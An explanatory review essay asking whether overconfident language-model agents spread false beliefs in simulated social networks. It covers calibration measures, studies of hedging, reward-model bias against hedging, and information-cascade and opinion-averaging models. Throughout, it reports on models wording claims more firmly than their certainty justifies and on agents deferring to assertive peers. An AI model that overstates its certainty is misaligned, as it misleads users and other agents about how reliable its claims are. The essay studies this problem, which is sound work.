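# Do Overconfident AI Agents Spread False Beliefs? Evidence from Simulated Social Networks

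## The hypothesis and what it would take to confirm it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state claims more firmly than the evidence allows. Developers and researchers increasingly connect these models so that one reads what another writes. An *agent* in such a group is a language model with a prompt, and sometimes a memory, that reads and responds to messages over repeated rounds. For example, an agent might give a 55% probability to the false claim that ethinylestradiol, a synthetic oestrogen, treats dry cough, but write only "Ethinylestradiol treats dry cough." Its neighbours, the agents that read its messages, can't tell from that sentence whether it was 55% or 99% sure. A neighbour that accepts the claim may then repeat it just as flatly, without knowing that the first agent had doubts.

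*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying this in simulated networks. Most of the paper is about measuring how firmly a model explains its verdicts on political claims, compared with how sure it is of them. One paragraph in an appendix on future applications suggests modelling social media discussion with language models of varying certainty and assertiveness, to see how these two properties affect the spread of beliefs. Ghafouri and colleagues conjecture that models prone to too much certainty or assertiveness may have their beliefs adopted and shared more often, even when the evidence for those beliefs is poor. They also conjecture that a model whose certainty and assertiveness match its reliability may be less likely to set off runaway cascades of misinformation. They ran no such simulation and leave large-scale simulations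 to future work.

Their case for using simulations rests on *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues compared answers from GPT-3, an early large language model, with those of human survey samples. The comparison covered descriptions of political partisans, votes, and patterns across closed-ended questions. It provides evidence about how a model answers on behalf of one person at a time, but not about whether simulated people persuade each other realistically, as the conjectures require.

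### Accuracy, certainty and assertiveness

People use "overconfident" for several different faults, and the hypothesis is hard to test without distinguishing them. *Accuracy* is how often an agent's answers are right. *Internal certainty* is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens (words or fragments of words), from how consistent its answers are across repeated samples, or by asking the model to state its certainty as a number. *Assertiveness* is how firmly a statement is worded, regardless of the writer's certainty or accuracy. For example, "it is certain that" is more assertive than "there is a possibility that".

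An agent is *overcertain* if its internal certainty is higher than its accuracy justifies, and *overassertive* if it words claims more firmly than its internal certainty justifies. The two faults can occur separately. Take four invented agents that are each right about 60% of the time on claims of a certain kind:

| Fault | Accuracy | Internal certainty | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% | "This may well be true, but I'm not sure." |
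| Overcertain | 60% | 95% | "This is almost certainly true." |
| Overassertive | 60% | 60% | "This is almost certainly true." |
| Both | 60% | 80% | "This is true beyond any doubt." |

An agent that is only overcertain and one that is only overassertive send the same sentence, so a neighbour that sees nothing else has no basis for treating them differently. The two agents might still behave differently later. An agent that is 95% confident presumably needs more contrary messages before it drops the claim than one that is 60% confident, and it keeps repeating the claim until then. Ghafouri and colleagues mention the two faults together, but the hypothesis could easily be true of only one.

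The usual standard for certainty is *calibration*. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*, the answers it gives with certainty *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. An agent that gives 100 answers at 90% certainty should therefore get about 90 of them right. If it gets 70, it is overcertain by 20 percentage points. The most common summary figure is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers sort a model's *n* answers into bins *B* by certainty, take the gap between accuracy and average certainty in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

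$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If the same agent also gives 100 answers at 60% certainty and gets 60 right, the gap in that second bin is zero, so the average error across the two bins is half of 0.20, or 0.10.

Because the figure uses absolute gaps, an agent that is 20 points too sure gets the same score as one that is 20 points too doubtful, though only the overconfident agent is a danger under the hypothesis. A classifier can also be calibrated without being accurate, or accurate without being calibrated, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the case of a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model looks well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. In a network, such an agent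 would state its true and false claims with equal confidence, so a good calibration score alone would be no reason to expect fewer false cascades from it.

*Miscalibration* can mean a mismatch between accuracy and certainty, or between certainty and assertiveness. The second mismatch has its own literature. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) hold that a model equally likely to produce two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives, and they score the gap between a model's certainty and the decisiveness of its text. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, call agreement between certainty and wording faithful calibration, to distinguish it from calibration against the facts. Ghafouri and colleagues define "epistemic calibration"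 in two ways, first as a match between wording and internal confidence, and later as a match between wording and actual reliability. The overcertain agent in the table meets the first definition but not the second. Their conjecture about cascades uses the stricter standard, which requires both certainty and wording to match reliability.

Firm wording can also express doubt, as in "Nobody can verify this figure." Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. One of their sample texts, an explanation about who pays for uninsured hospital patients in Florida, scored 0.68 out of 1 for assertiveness, although much of it explains why the claim is hard to check. An experiment on spreading beliefs therefore has to record what an agent asserts as well as how firmly.

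### What a simulated network is

In a simulated social network, a program passes information between connected agents, each of which is a node in the network. In every round, the agents receive information from their neighbours and respond. The experimenter then asks each agent a fixed question, called a *belief probe*, to find out its current position on a claim. A change from not accepting the claim to accepting it is an *adoption*, and a chain of adoptions that spreads from one or a few agents to others is a *cascade*. For example, in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) built networks of 48 agents and tested them on 20 medical statements, one per run, including the false one about ethinylestradiol. They probed each agent's belief once before any contact and again in each of ten rounds.

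A simulation can test this hypothesis only if agents can perceive how certain or assertive other agents are. In the design of Savcisens and colleagues, an agent learns how many of its neighbours agree with the statement, disagree or are unsure, and which social roles they hold, such as physician or mathematician. It never sees what they write. A neighbour at 55% and a neighbour at 99% both count as one agent that agrees, so the agent can't tell how certain or assertive either is. The design suits the questions they asked about roles, specialised models and network shape, but it cannot test this hypothesis. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), by contrast, agents keep private memories and publish articles to a shared, searchable web. Agents can therefore at least read how others word a claim, and the experimenters can follow how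 far and how fast a false claim gains acceptance.

### Three links

The hypothesis is really a chain of three claims:

1. Language models are miscalibrated: overcertain, overassertive or both.
2. Agents give more weight to firm statements than to hedged ones.
3. This local effect grows, over many agents and rounds, into larger or more frequent cascades of false belief.

Each can hold while the next fails.

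Miscalibration is the easiest to establish because testing for it requires only one model and a set of questions. Liu and Cohan found mismatches between wording and certainty in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on how well their wording matches their certainty, and calls this alignment weak.

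None of this matters to a network if the agents reading the text ignore its tone. They might judge a claim by what they already know about the subject, or count how many neighbours endorse it. The second claim could also fail in practice if every agent is equally overassertive, because no message would stand out as firmer than the rest and a preference for firm messages would have no effect. There is some evidence that the preference exists. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which agents revised their choices when their own confidence was low and their peers seemed highly confident. But a peer may seem confident for reasons other than its wording, and an agent that gives way only when unsure may be harder to mislead about things it knows.

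If agents favour firm statements, well-supported claims travel further in a group of calibrated agents, because these agents word such claims firmly and hedge the shaky ones. Overassertive agents word both kinds alike, so well-supported claims lose that advantage. This seems the best reason to expect *false* beliefs in particular to gain, because firm wording alone should help true claims too, including corrections. A simulation that starts only false claims would miss the effect on true ones. It could show more spread under firm wording without showing that the agents end up believing a larger share of falsehoods.

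Even then the effect may stay small. If each agent that adopts a claim persuades an average of 0.2 others when it hedges and 0.5 when it is firm, the chain of persuasion dies out either way. It reaches an average of 1.25 agents with hedged wording and 2 with firm wording, counting the agent that started it. But the same increase of 0.3 from a starting point of 0.8 gives 1.1, and the chain can then keep growing until few agents are left to persuade. This arithmetic assumes that chains never overlap, but in real networks they do. So even a careful experiment on a single reader cannot show whether a preference for firm wording is harmless or serious across a network.

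Experiments on groups give further reason not to infer a group's behavior from that of its members alone. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that agents that had looked unbiased when tested alone developed a collective bias through repeated interaction. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies persuasion on five networks taken from Twitter, with 18 to 42 nodes each. Exposure through peers, competition between persuaders and the type of network all affected how beliefs changed, and neither the persuader's reach nor its explicit output was enough to explain the changes. Many of them did not show up in the agents' messages. The study used only two random seeds, so the details are uncertain, but the result counts against any account that explains the spread of beliefs entirely by wording.

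False beliefs can spread without overconfidence, through agents that copy the majority or share the same gap in knowledge, so a cascade in a simulation is not by itself evidence for the hypothesis. To confirm it, an experiment would have to raise agents' certainty or assertiveness, keep everything else fixed, and find that false cascades become larger or more frequent.

### Stand-ins for people, or agents in their own right

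Researchers run these simulations for two purposes, and a result that serves one may be useless for the other.

In the first use, agents stand in for people. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using them this way to model social media. This is attractive because experiments on real populations are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. But Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, object that an agent can produce a convincing transcript as a voter or a patient while making decisions in a way nothing like a person's. They add that much of what people come to believe depends on what a platform shows them, which a simulation leaves out if its agents only exchange messages. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) treats as an open question whether agents reproduce the known relationships between people's social circumstances and their susceptibility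 to false claims. If agents give firm wording more or less weight than people do, a simulated cascade will be the wrong size even if everything else about it is right.

In the second use, the agents are the population of interest. Lee and colleagues argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, and they list misinformation cascades among the behaviours that may arise in them. Large populations of this kind already exist. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like platform where only AI agents post. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how errors may spread from agent to agent and to the people who rely on them. Ghafouri and colleagues also touch on this use when they worry that an overconfident agent may override valid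 counterarguments in debates between models.

For this second purpose, the agents have to resemble the ones companies deploy, rather than people, in their underlying models, their instructions, and what they can read and remember. This is also a demanding condition, because small choices can change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. They kept the content of an agent's persona the same and changed only its layout, from prose to a list or a table. This shifted cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points with one model and by 1 point with another. They were criticizing studies that use agents as stand-ins for people, where a swing as large as the first suggests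 that the result comes from the formatting. For research on agents themselves, that swing is a real fact about one model, and a reason to repeat any finding about cascades on several others.

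## Measuring how firmly models speak and how sure they are

To compare GPT-4's wording with its certainty, Ghafouri and colleagues first needed a way to score each.

### GPT-4's verdicts on political statements

Fourteen people rated the assertiveness of 800 texts from 0 (not at all assertive) to 10 (extremely assertive). The texts came in equal numbers from five sources: persuasive arguments collected by the AI company Anthropic, reader comments from the Globe and Mail, posts from Reddit's Change My View forum, scientific claims, and fact-checking arguments written by Meta's Llama 3 model. A typical rater's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average, so people broadly, but not completely, agree on what sounds assertive.

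The researchers then trained several models to predict these ratings. The best of the original set, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. Its advantage shrank when they tested it on a source left out of training. The average error was then 1.08, against 1.71 for an older model built for science writing. GPT-4o's error was highest, at 1.42, on the Llama fact-checks, which most resemble the texts it would later score. The final scorer's training data included such texts, so its error on them was probably lower.

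They had GPT-4 judge the statements in LIAR, a set of 12,800 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated for truth. GPT-4 explained each verdict, and the scorer measured how assertive the explanation was. GPT-4 also gave each statement a score, from which they derived its certainty. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that they rose together perfectly and 0 would mean no relation. They conclude that GPT-4's wording is a poor guide to how sure it is.

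A survey tested whether people judge assertiveness the way the scorer does. GPT-4o rewrote each of GPT-4's explanations in a softer and a firmer version, with instructions to make the firmer one sound like a confident chief executive. In the United States, 467 people rated four explanations each, giving 1,868 ratings. Their ratings correlated with the scorer's at 0.59. Certainty and scored assertiveness correlated at only 0.05, not significantly different from zero.

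The 0.05 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Rewriting an explanation changes its wording but not its certainty score, which alone lowers the correlation. Among the middle versions, apparently GPT-4's originals, the correlation was 0.14, also not significant. The reported p-values imply only about 80 texts of each version, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.35, which includes the 0.3 found on LIAR.

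The 0.59 correlation has the opposite problem, because texts deliberately written to range from soft to firm are easy to tell apart. The scorer's ratings and the public's correlated at 0.40 within the middle versions and at 0.05 within the soft versions. The scorer can evidently distinguish a hedged text from a firm one, but it can't rank hedged texts by how hedged they are.

### What the certainty score measures

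A more basic doubt about the certainty score concerns its scale. The method comes from *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 rated each statement from 0, "definitively false", to 100, "definitively true". A model is least sure at 50 on that scale, and Pelrine's team used the scores that way. When they dropped the statements GPT-4 had scored between 49 and 51, its accuracy on a newer set of PolitiFact claims rose from 71% to 81%.

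Ghafouri and colleagues convert the scores to probabilities by fitting a curve to statements with known labels. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, so a low score still means "probably false". In one caption they define certainty as the predicted probability that a statement is true. When they chose explanations to label by hand, they took the most from scores around 50, where they thought GPT-4 was most likely to say it lacked information. The main text is less clear, because it describes an uncertainty score attached to each classification. But a certainty of 3% in a true-or-false verdict makes little sense, since the model would then give 97% to the opposite verdict.

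If the score is the probability of truth, a statement that GPT-4 firmly rejects counts as one it is unsure about. The paper's four sample explanations show how much this matters:

| Explanation | Certainty score | Assertiveness | The paper's label | Certainty in the verdict, if the score is the probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan was America's longest war | 0.73 | 0.64 | calibrated | 73% (true) |
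| The environment must come before growth | 0.04 | 0.42 | calibrated | 96% (false) |
| Trump suggested negotiating down the national debt | 0.68 | 0.00 | uncalibrated | 68% (true) |
| Insured Floridians pay $2,000 per hospital stay for the uninsured | 0.03 | 0.68 | uncalibrated | 97% (false) |

The Florida explanation is meant to show a model that sounds much surer than it is. On the other reading, GPT-4 was almost certain that the claim was false but rejected it fairly cautiously, so its wording was, if anything, too soft. The label "calibrated" would also no longer fit the text on the environment, because it describes a doubtful model writing a mild text, not one that is 96% sure.

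These samples also raise doubts about the scorer. It gave 0.42 to a text containing "the undeniable truth" and 0.00 to one stating that Trump "did indeed suggest" the idea.

A simple case shows the possible effect on the correlation. Suppose that a model gives five statements probabilities of truth of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95, and always words its verdicts exactly as firmly as it should. Its firmest texts are then at the two ends. The correlation between assertiveness and the probability of truth is zero, though the model is perfectly calibrated in its wording. The remedy is to use whichever is larger, the probability *p* or its complement:

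$$\text{certainty} = \max(p,\; 1-p)$$

In this example, the correlation then becomes 1. The real LIAR figure could rise or fall after the same correction, and someone could check because the code and data are public. Ghafouri and colleagues report that GPT-4 still looks overassertive after they control for texts that firmly assert a lack of information, but that is a different problem from confident rejection. Until someone recomputes it, the correlation of 0.3 is weak evidence that GPT-4's wording doesn't match its certainty.

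They also acknowledge a limit that would remain after any correction. They tested whether assertiveness and certainty rise and fall together, not whether assertiveness is at the right level. If GPT-4 had written every explanation 20 points more firmly, the correlation would be the same, but the conjecture about cascades is about the level of assertiveness.

### Three ways to estimate internal certainty

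Nobody can observe a model's internal certainty directly, and the estimates don't always agree.

One method measures how sure a model is from its *token probabilities*. For a true-or-false question, an obvious measure is the probability the model gives to the word "True". Free text is harder because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore argue for computing uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens. Companies with closed models often withhold the probabilities.

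Another method, repeated sampling, is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Liu and Cohan use a second model to check whether each new answer contradicts the original sentence. If two of ten do, the certainty is 80%. Repeated sampling was the most robust signal in tests reported in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also get a high certainty score. That score is accurate as a measure of certainty, since such a model really is overcertain.

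The easiest method is to ask the model for a *stated number*, but models, like people, give certain numbers especially often. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout and colleagues, 2024) found that an early GPT-4 often answered between 70 and 90. This habit may come partly from training text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 appears unusually often in newspaper articles, which quote people expressing absolute certainty, and that 50 appears more often in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

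Rivera and colleagues also compared ways of estimating GPT-4's certainty on the same LIAR statements. When GPT-4 stated its certainty in the same reply as its verdict, the expected calibration error was 0.31. Asking in a follow-up prompt reduced it to 0.26. Estimates based on ten samples had errors from 0.14 to 0.38, depending on how the researchers summarised the samples. The best used the average distance of the truth scores from 50, much like the correction suggested above, while the worst used only the spread of the ten scores. Distance from 50 still did fairly well (0.17) when the randomness in GPT-4's answers was set to zero, so most of its information came from the scores themselves rather than from disagreement between samples. Combining distance from 50 with the follow-up question reduced the error to 0.08. The same model on the same statements can therefore look well calibrated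 or badly miscalibrated, so a claim that agents are overcertain is hard to interpret without knowing how their certainty was measured.

Certainty is even harder to measure in agents that act over many steps. Lin and colleagues tracked the stated confidence of four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. It did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. The agents were using tools rather than conversing, but a simulated network also runs for many rounds, so its agents' certainty at the start may be a poor predictor of their certainty at the end.

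### Whether hedging words track certainty

To compare a model's wording with its certainty, researchers also have to decide how much certainty each phrase conveys. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, assign hedges to ranges of probability taken from studies of human readers. But in research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

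*MetaFaith* (2025) turns the comparison into a score. It splits a response *R* to a question *Q* into *N* assertions, and takes the gap between the decisiveness of each assertion and the model's confidence in it:

$$F(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

The paper gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the decisiveness of the two assertions is 1.0 and 0.5, and the model's confidence in them is 1.0 and 0.9, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the score is 0.8. Here the model hedged too much on the birth year. Unlike a correlation, the score also drops when a model is too firm throughout.

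Earlier models rarely hedged unless someone asked. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) tested nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. Across prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time. Answers that sounded certain were right more often, but still only 53% of the time.

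People in a related experiment relied on plain answers almost 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with a phrase like "I'm certain". A model can therefore be overassertive just by leaving out a hedge, even if it uses no emphatic language.

By 2025 the problem looked more like inconsistency. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings. The models played roles such as an employee hoping to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed certainty in words or numbers, or in neither. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration errors for stated numbers reached 44%, and the relationship between firm wording and correct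 answers ranged from perfect to reversed. Simulated networks often give agents social roles, so a role meant only to add realism could change how assertive an agent is.

All these tests except Ulmer's compare a model's wording with how people interpret it. A model could conceivably use hedges in its own way, saying "perhaps" whenever it is 80% sure, and other agents might learn what it means. Liu and Cohan tested this idea with questions from 11 datasets. They estimated a model's certainty by repeated sampling and, for each hedge, averaged it over the sentences where the hedge appeared. They then checked whether the hedge kept that meaning elsewhere.

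The average certainty for each hedge carried over only partly to other datasets. For GPT-5, it missed the actual certainty by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were nearly interchangeable. Their average certainties varied by only about 8% of their mean, compared with 16% for GPT-5. Most models seemed to rank their expressions consistently across datasets, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as an expression. When it was excluded, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B.

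An agent reading these models' answers could learn something from whether they hedge a claim, but not much from which hedge they choose. Hedges may be less informative in ordinary use, because the experiment instructed models to hedge when uncertain. The tests also used questions with short answers, whereas an agent in a discussion might write several paragraphs.

### Why preference training favours firm wording

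Part of the explanation is how developers train chatbots after the initial training on large amounts of text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged responses, or the reward model gives them lower scores, the chatbot learns to avoid hedging even when it is uncertain.

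Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the assertiveness of responses and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Zhou and colleagues found a narrower bias in existing preference data. Hedges were more common in rejected responses (5.0%) than in chosen ones (4.5%), but so were expressions of strong certainty, by a smaller margin. The annotators seem to have penalised doubt without rewarding strong certainty. The two findings are consistent if a plain statement already sounds assertive, as it did to the participants who relied on one.

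A reward model trained on such data showed the same preference more strongly, with average scores of 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. More recent reward models also penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

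These biases are in the training signal, and showing that they also change the chatbot requires more evidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) come closest to showing this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They compared small open models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. The researchers also attached random confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models consistently favored the versions with higher scores, even when people had rejected the answer.

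Finally, they adjusted a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and trained chatbots with it. On school mathematics problems, calibration error was 6.4 points lower than after standard training, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A comparison group was trained on the same requests for confidence but with the old reward model, and ended up less well calibrated. This is good evidence that the reward model causes some of the overconfidence, at least in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

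It is less clear whether preference training also makes models too sure of their answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which token probabilities were less well calibrated after such training, while the confidence models stated in numbers was better calibrated. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence became less well calibrated. Firm wording also comes from earlier training. Ulmer's team examined four collections of example conversations that developers use at an earlier stage, and in three of them expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt. The experiments on reward models used open ones, so they do not directly measure the bias in the training of commercial chatbots.

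Developers can change the incentive. A reward that only counts correct answers makes a guess worthwhile however unlikely it is to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with certainty *p* then gains by answering only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

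If the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if λ is 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. Training with different penalties produced models with different degrees of caution. Stating the penalty in a prompt had almost no effect on the leading models of the time, so telling simulated agents to be careful may not make them careful.

Another approach is to rewrite the model's answers without changing the model. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* adjusts the hedges in a finished response to match an estimate of certainty, which works better than instructions in the prompt. The adjusted hedges can be only as accurate as the estimate, and the better estimates need repeated sampling for every answer.

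## What mathematical models predict about overconfident agents

Whether overconfidence in individual agents leads to false beliefs across a group depends on how agents combine what they read with what they already think. Economists, sociologists and mathematicians modeled this process long before language models existed. Their models show where overcertainty and overassertiveness could each do harm, and roughly how much, although they weren't built to study wording.

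### Copying the first speakers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently showed the same thing that year. In the simplest version of the model, agents decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each agent has one piece of private evidence, which supports the correct answer with probability *p*. It also sees what every earlier agent decided, but not the evidence behind those decisions.

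Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and that the first agent, A, accepts the claim. The next agent, B, can infer that A's evidence supported it. If B's evidence supports it too, B accepts. If B's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out and B tosses a coin. If B accepts, the third agent, C, knows that A's evidence was favourable and that B's probably was. Even if C's own evidence is unfavourable, the claim is about 57% likely to be true, so C accepts it. C would have accepted whatever its evidence was, so the next agent learns nothing from C's decision. That agent is therefore in the same position as C, and so is every agent after it.

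Economists call this an *information cascade*. The term covers only chains of adoption in which agents disregard their own evidence, whereas "cascade" alone can mean any chain of adoptions.

The chance of a wrong outcome follows from the first two decisions. If the claim is true, both agents accept it with probability 0.595 and both reject it with probability 0.195, and either result settles the matter for everyone else. With probability 0.21 they disagree. Their evidence then cancels out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. In general,

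$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

Adding more agents doesn't help. By comparison, if 11 agents each reported their own evidence and the majority decided, the group would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

Now suppose that A words its claim so firmly that the others take it to be nearly certain. B and everyone after it then copy A whatever their own evidence, so the group is wrong whenever A is, which is 30% of the time. A smaller perceived advantage would be enough, since Bikhchandani and colleagues found that everyone copies the first agent if its evidence is even slightly better than theirs. They called such an agent a "fashion leader". Their leader really is better informed, but an overassertive agent could get the same deference without better evidence.

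In this model, overassertiveness makes false beliefs only slightly more common but much harder to correct. The increase from 25% to 30% is small because copying already wastes most of the group's evidence, leaving little for an overassertive agent to spoil. An ordinary information cascade is easy to correct because it rests on the evidence of only a few agents. After A and B have both accepted a false claim, agents with contrary evidence of their own stop copying if they see a single public piece of contrary evidence, no stronger than their own. If they believe that A is 99% likely to be right, they need five such pieces.

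The original 25% depends on agents seeing only each other's verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, explains that a large group would almost certainly reach the right answer if agents could see each other's evidence. Accurate hedging could have much of the same effect. When B accepts the claim after A, it is 84% sure if its own evidence agreed with A's, but only 50% sure if it tossed a coin. C can't tell these cases apart if B writes "this is true" in both, but can work out what B saw if B writes "very likely" in the first and "it could go either way" in the second.

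So the greater harm of flat wording may be that it hides every agent's doubts, even if no single agent sounds more confident than the rest. Better hedging would only partly fix this. According to the survey, wrong cascades remain possible whenever agents choose from a fixed list of separate options, and a small stock of hedges is such a list. Agents also have to understand one another's hedges, and Liu and Cohan found that the certainty behind a given hedge varies between datasets.

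The survey also mentions an old precaution against fashion leaders. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so junior judges committed to a vote before hearing from senior ones. The designer of a group of AI agents could similarly have the most assertive agent speak last.

### When overconfidence helps a group

In the same model, some overconfidence improves the outcome. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people act on their own evidence when others would copy the people before them, which reveals that evidence to everyone who comes later.

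Suppose B slightly overrates its own evidence. When that evidence conflicts with A's decision, B follows the evidence instead of tossing a coin, so C can infer B's evidence from B's choice. If each agent's evidence is right 70% of the time, the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer falls from 25% to 19%. It falls to about 16% if every agent that would otherwise toss a coin follows its own evidence.

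Stronger overconfidence harms the overconfident agents themselves. In this example, an agent that ignores an established consensus is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% if it had copied. In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident individuals make more mistakes and so die more often. The best proportion of overconfident individuals depends on the size of the group, how overconfident they are, and how accurate private evidence is.

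Groups of language models may not get this benefit. It requires C to know that B is merely confident, not better informed. If C mistakes B's confidence for better information, it copies B, and the group is again wrong 30% of the time. The agents also need independent evidence. Twenty copies of one model have the same training, so a copy that insists on its first answer may give the others little new information.

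*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) examines how much agents should discount what others say. Agents in its model misjudge the quality of other agents' evidence. If they underrate it slightly, they are more likely to overturn a wrong consensus, and the group learns efficiently. Learning fails if they overrate it or underrate it too much. Overassertive wording would push agents towards overrating each other's evidence, at least if they take the wording at face value.

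The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a related benefit of slow agreement in scientific communities. In simulations he published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between two methods, test the one they think is better, and share the results. If everyone sees all the results, the group agrees sooner, but an unlucky early run is more likely to make everyone abandon the better method and never test it again. Sparser communication and strong initial opinions each keep both methods in use for longer, although together they can delay agreement too long. Overcertain agents might help a group in the same way if they keep gathering evidence. If they only exchange messages, the delay produces no new evidence about which of them is right.

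### Averaging opinions

Agents in a simulated network usually hear from the same neighbours many times, and can change their minds in any round. Models of averaging fit this better than a queue of one-time decisions. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent has a belief between 0 and 1, and in every round it replaces this belief with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

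$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s belief, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If information can get from every agent to every other, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own belief, all the agents end up with the same belief, which is a weighted average of their starting beliefs. An agent's weight in that average is its *long-run influence*.

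Suppose that one agent is loud. Every other agent gives it a weight of 0.3, and it gives itself a weight of *s*. Its long-run influence *v* must equal the part it keeps for itself plus the part it gains from the others:

$$v = sv + 0.3(1-v), \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{0.3}{1.3-s}$$

If the loud agent gives its own belief a weight of 0.3, its influence is 0.30. With a weight of 0.9, its influence is 0.75, because the others move towards it in every round while it barely moves towards them. With a weight of 1, it never changes its belief and is called a *stubborn agent*. The others eventually adopt its belief completely.

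The others don't have to trust a stubborn agent much for this to happen. If they give the loud agent a weight of *h* instead of 0.3, the odds form of the same equation is

$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{h}{1-s}$$

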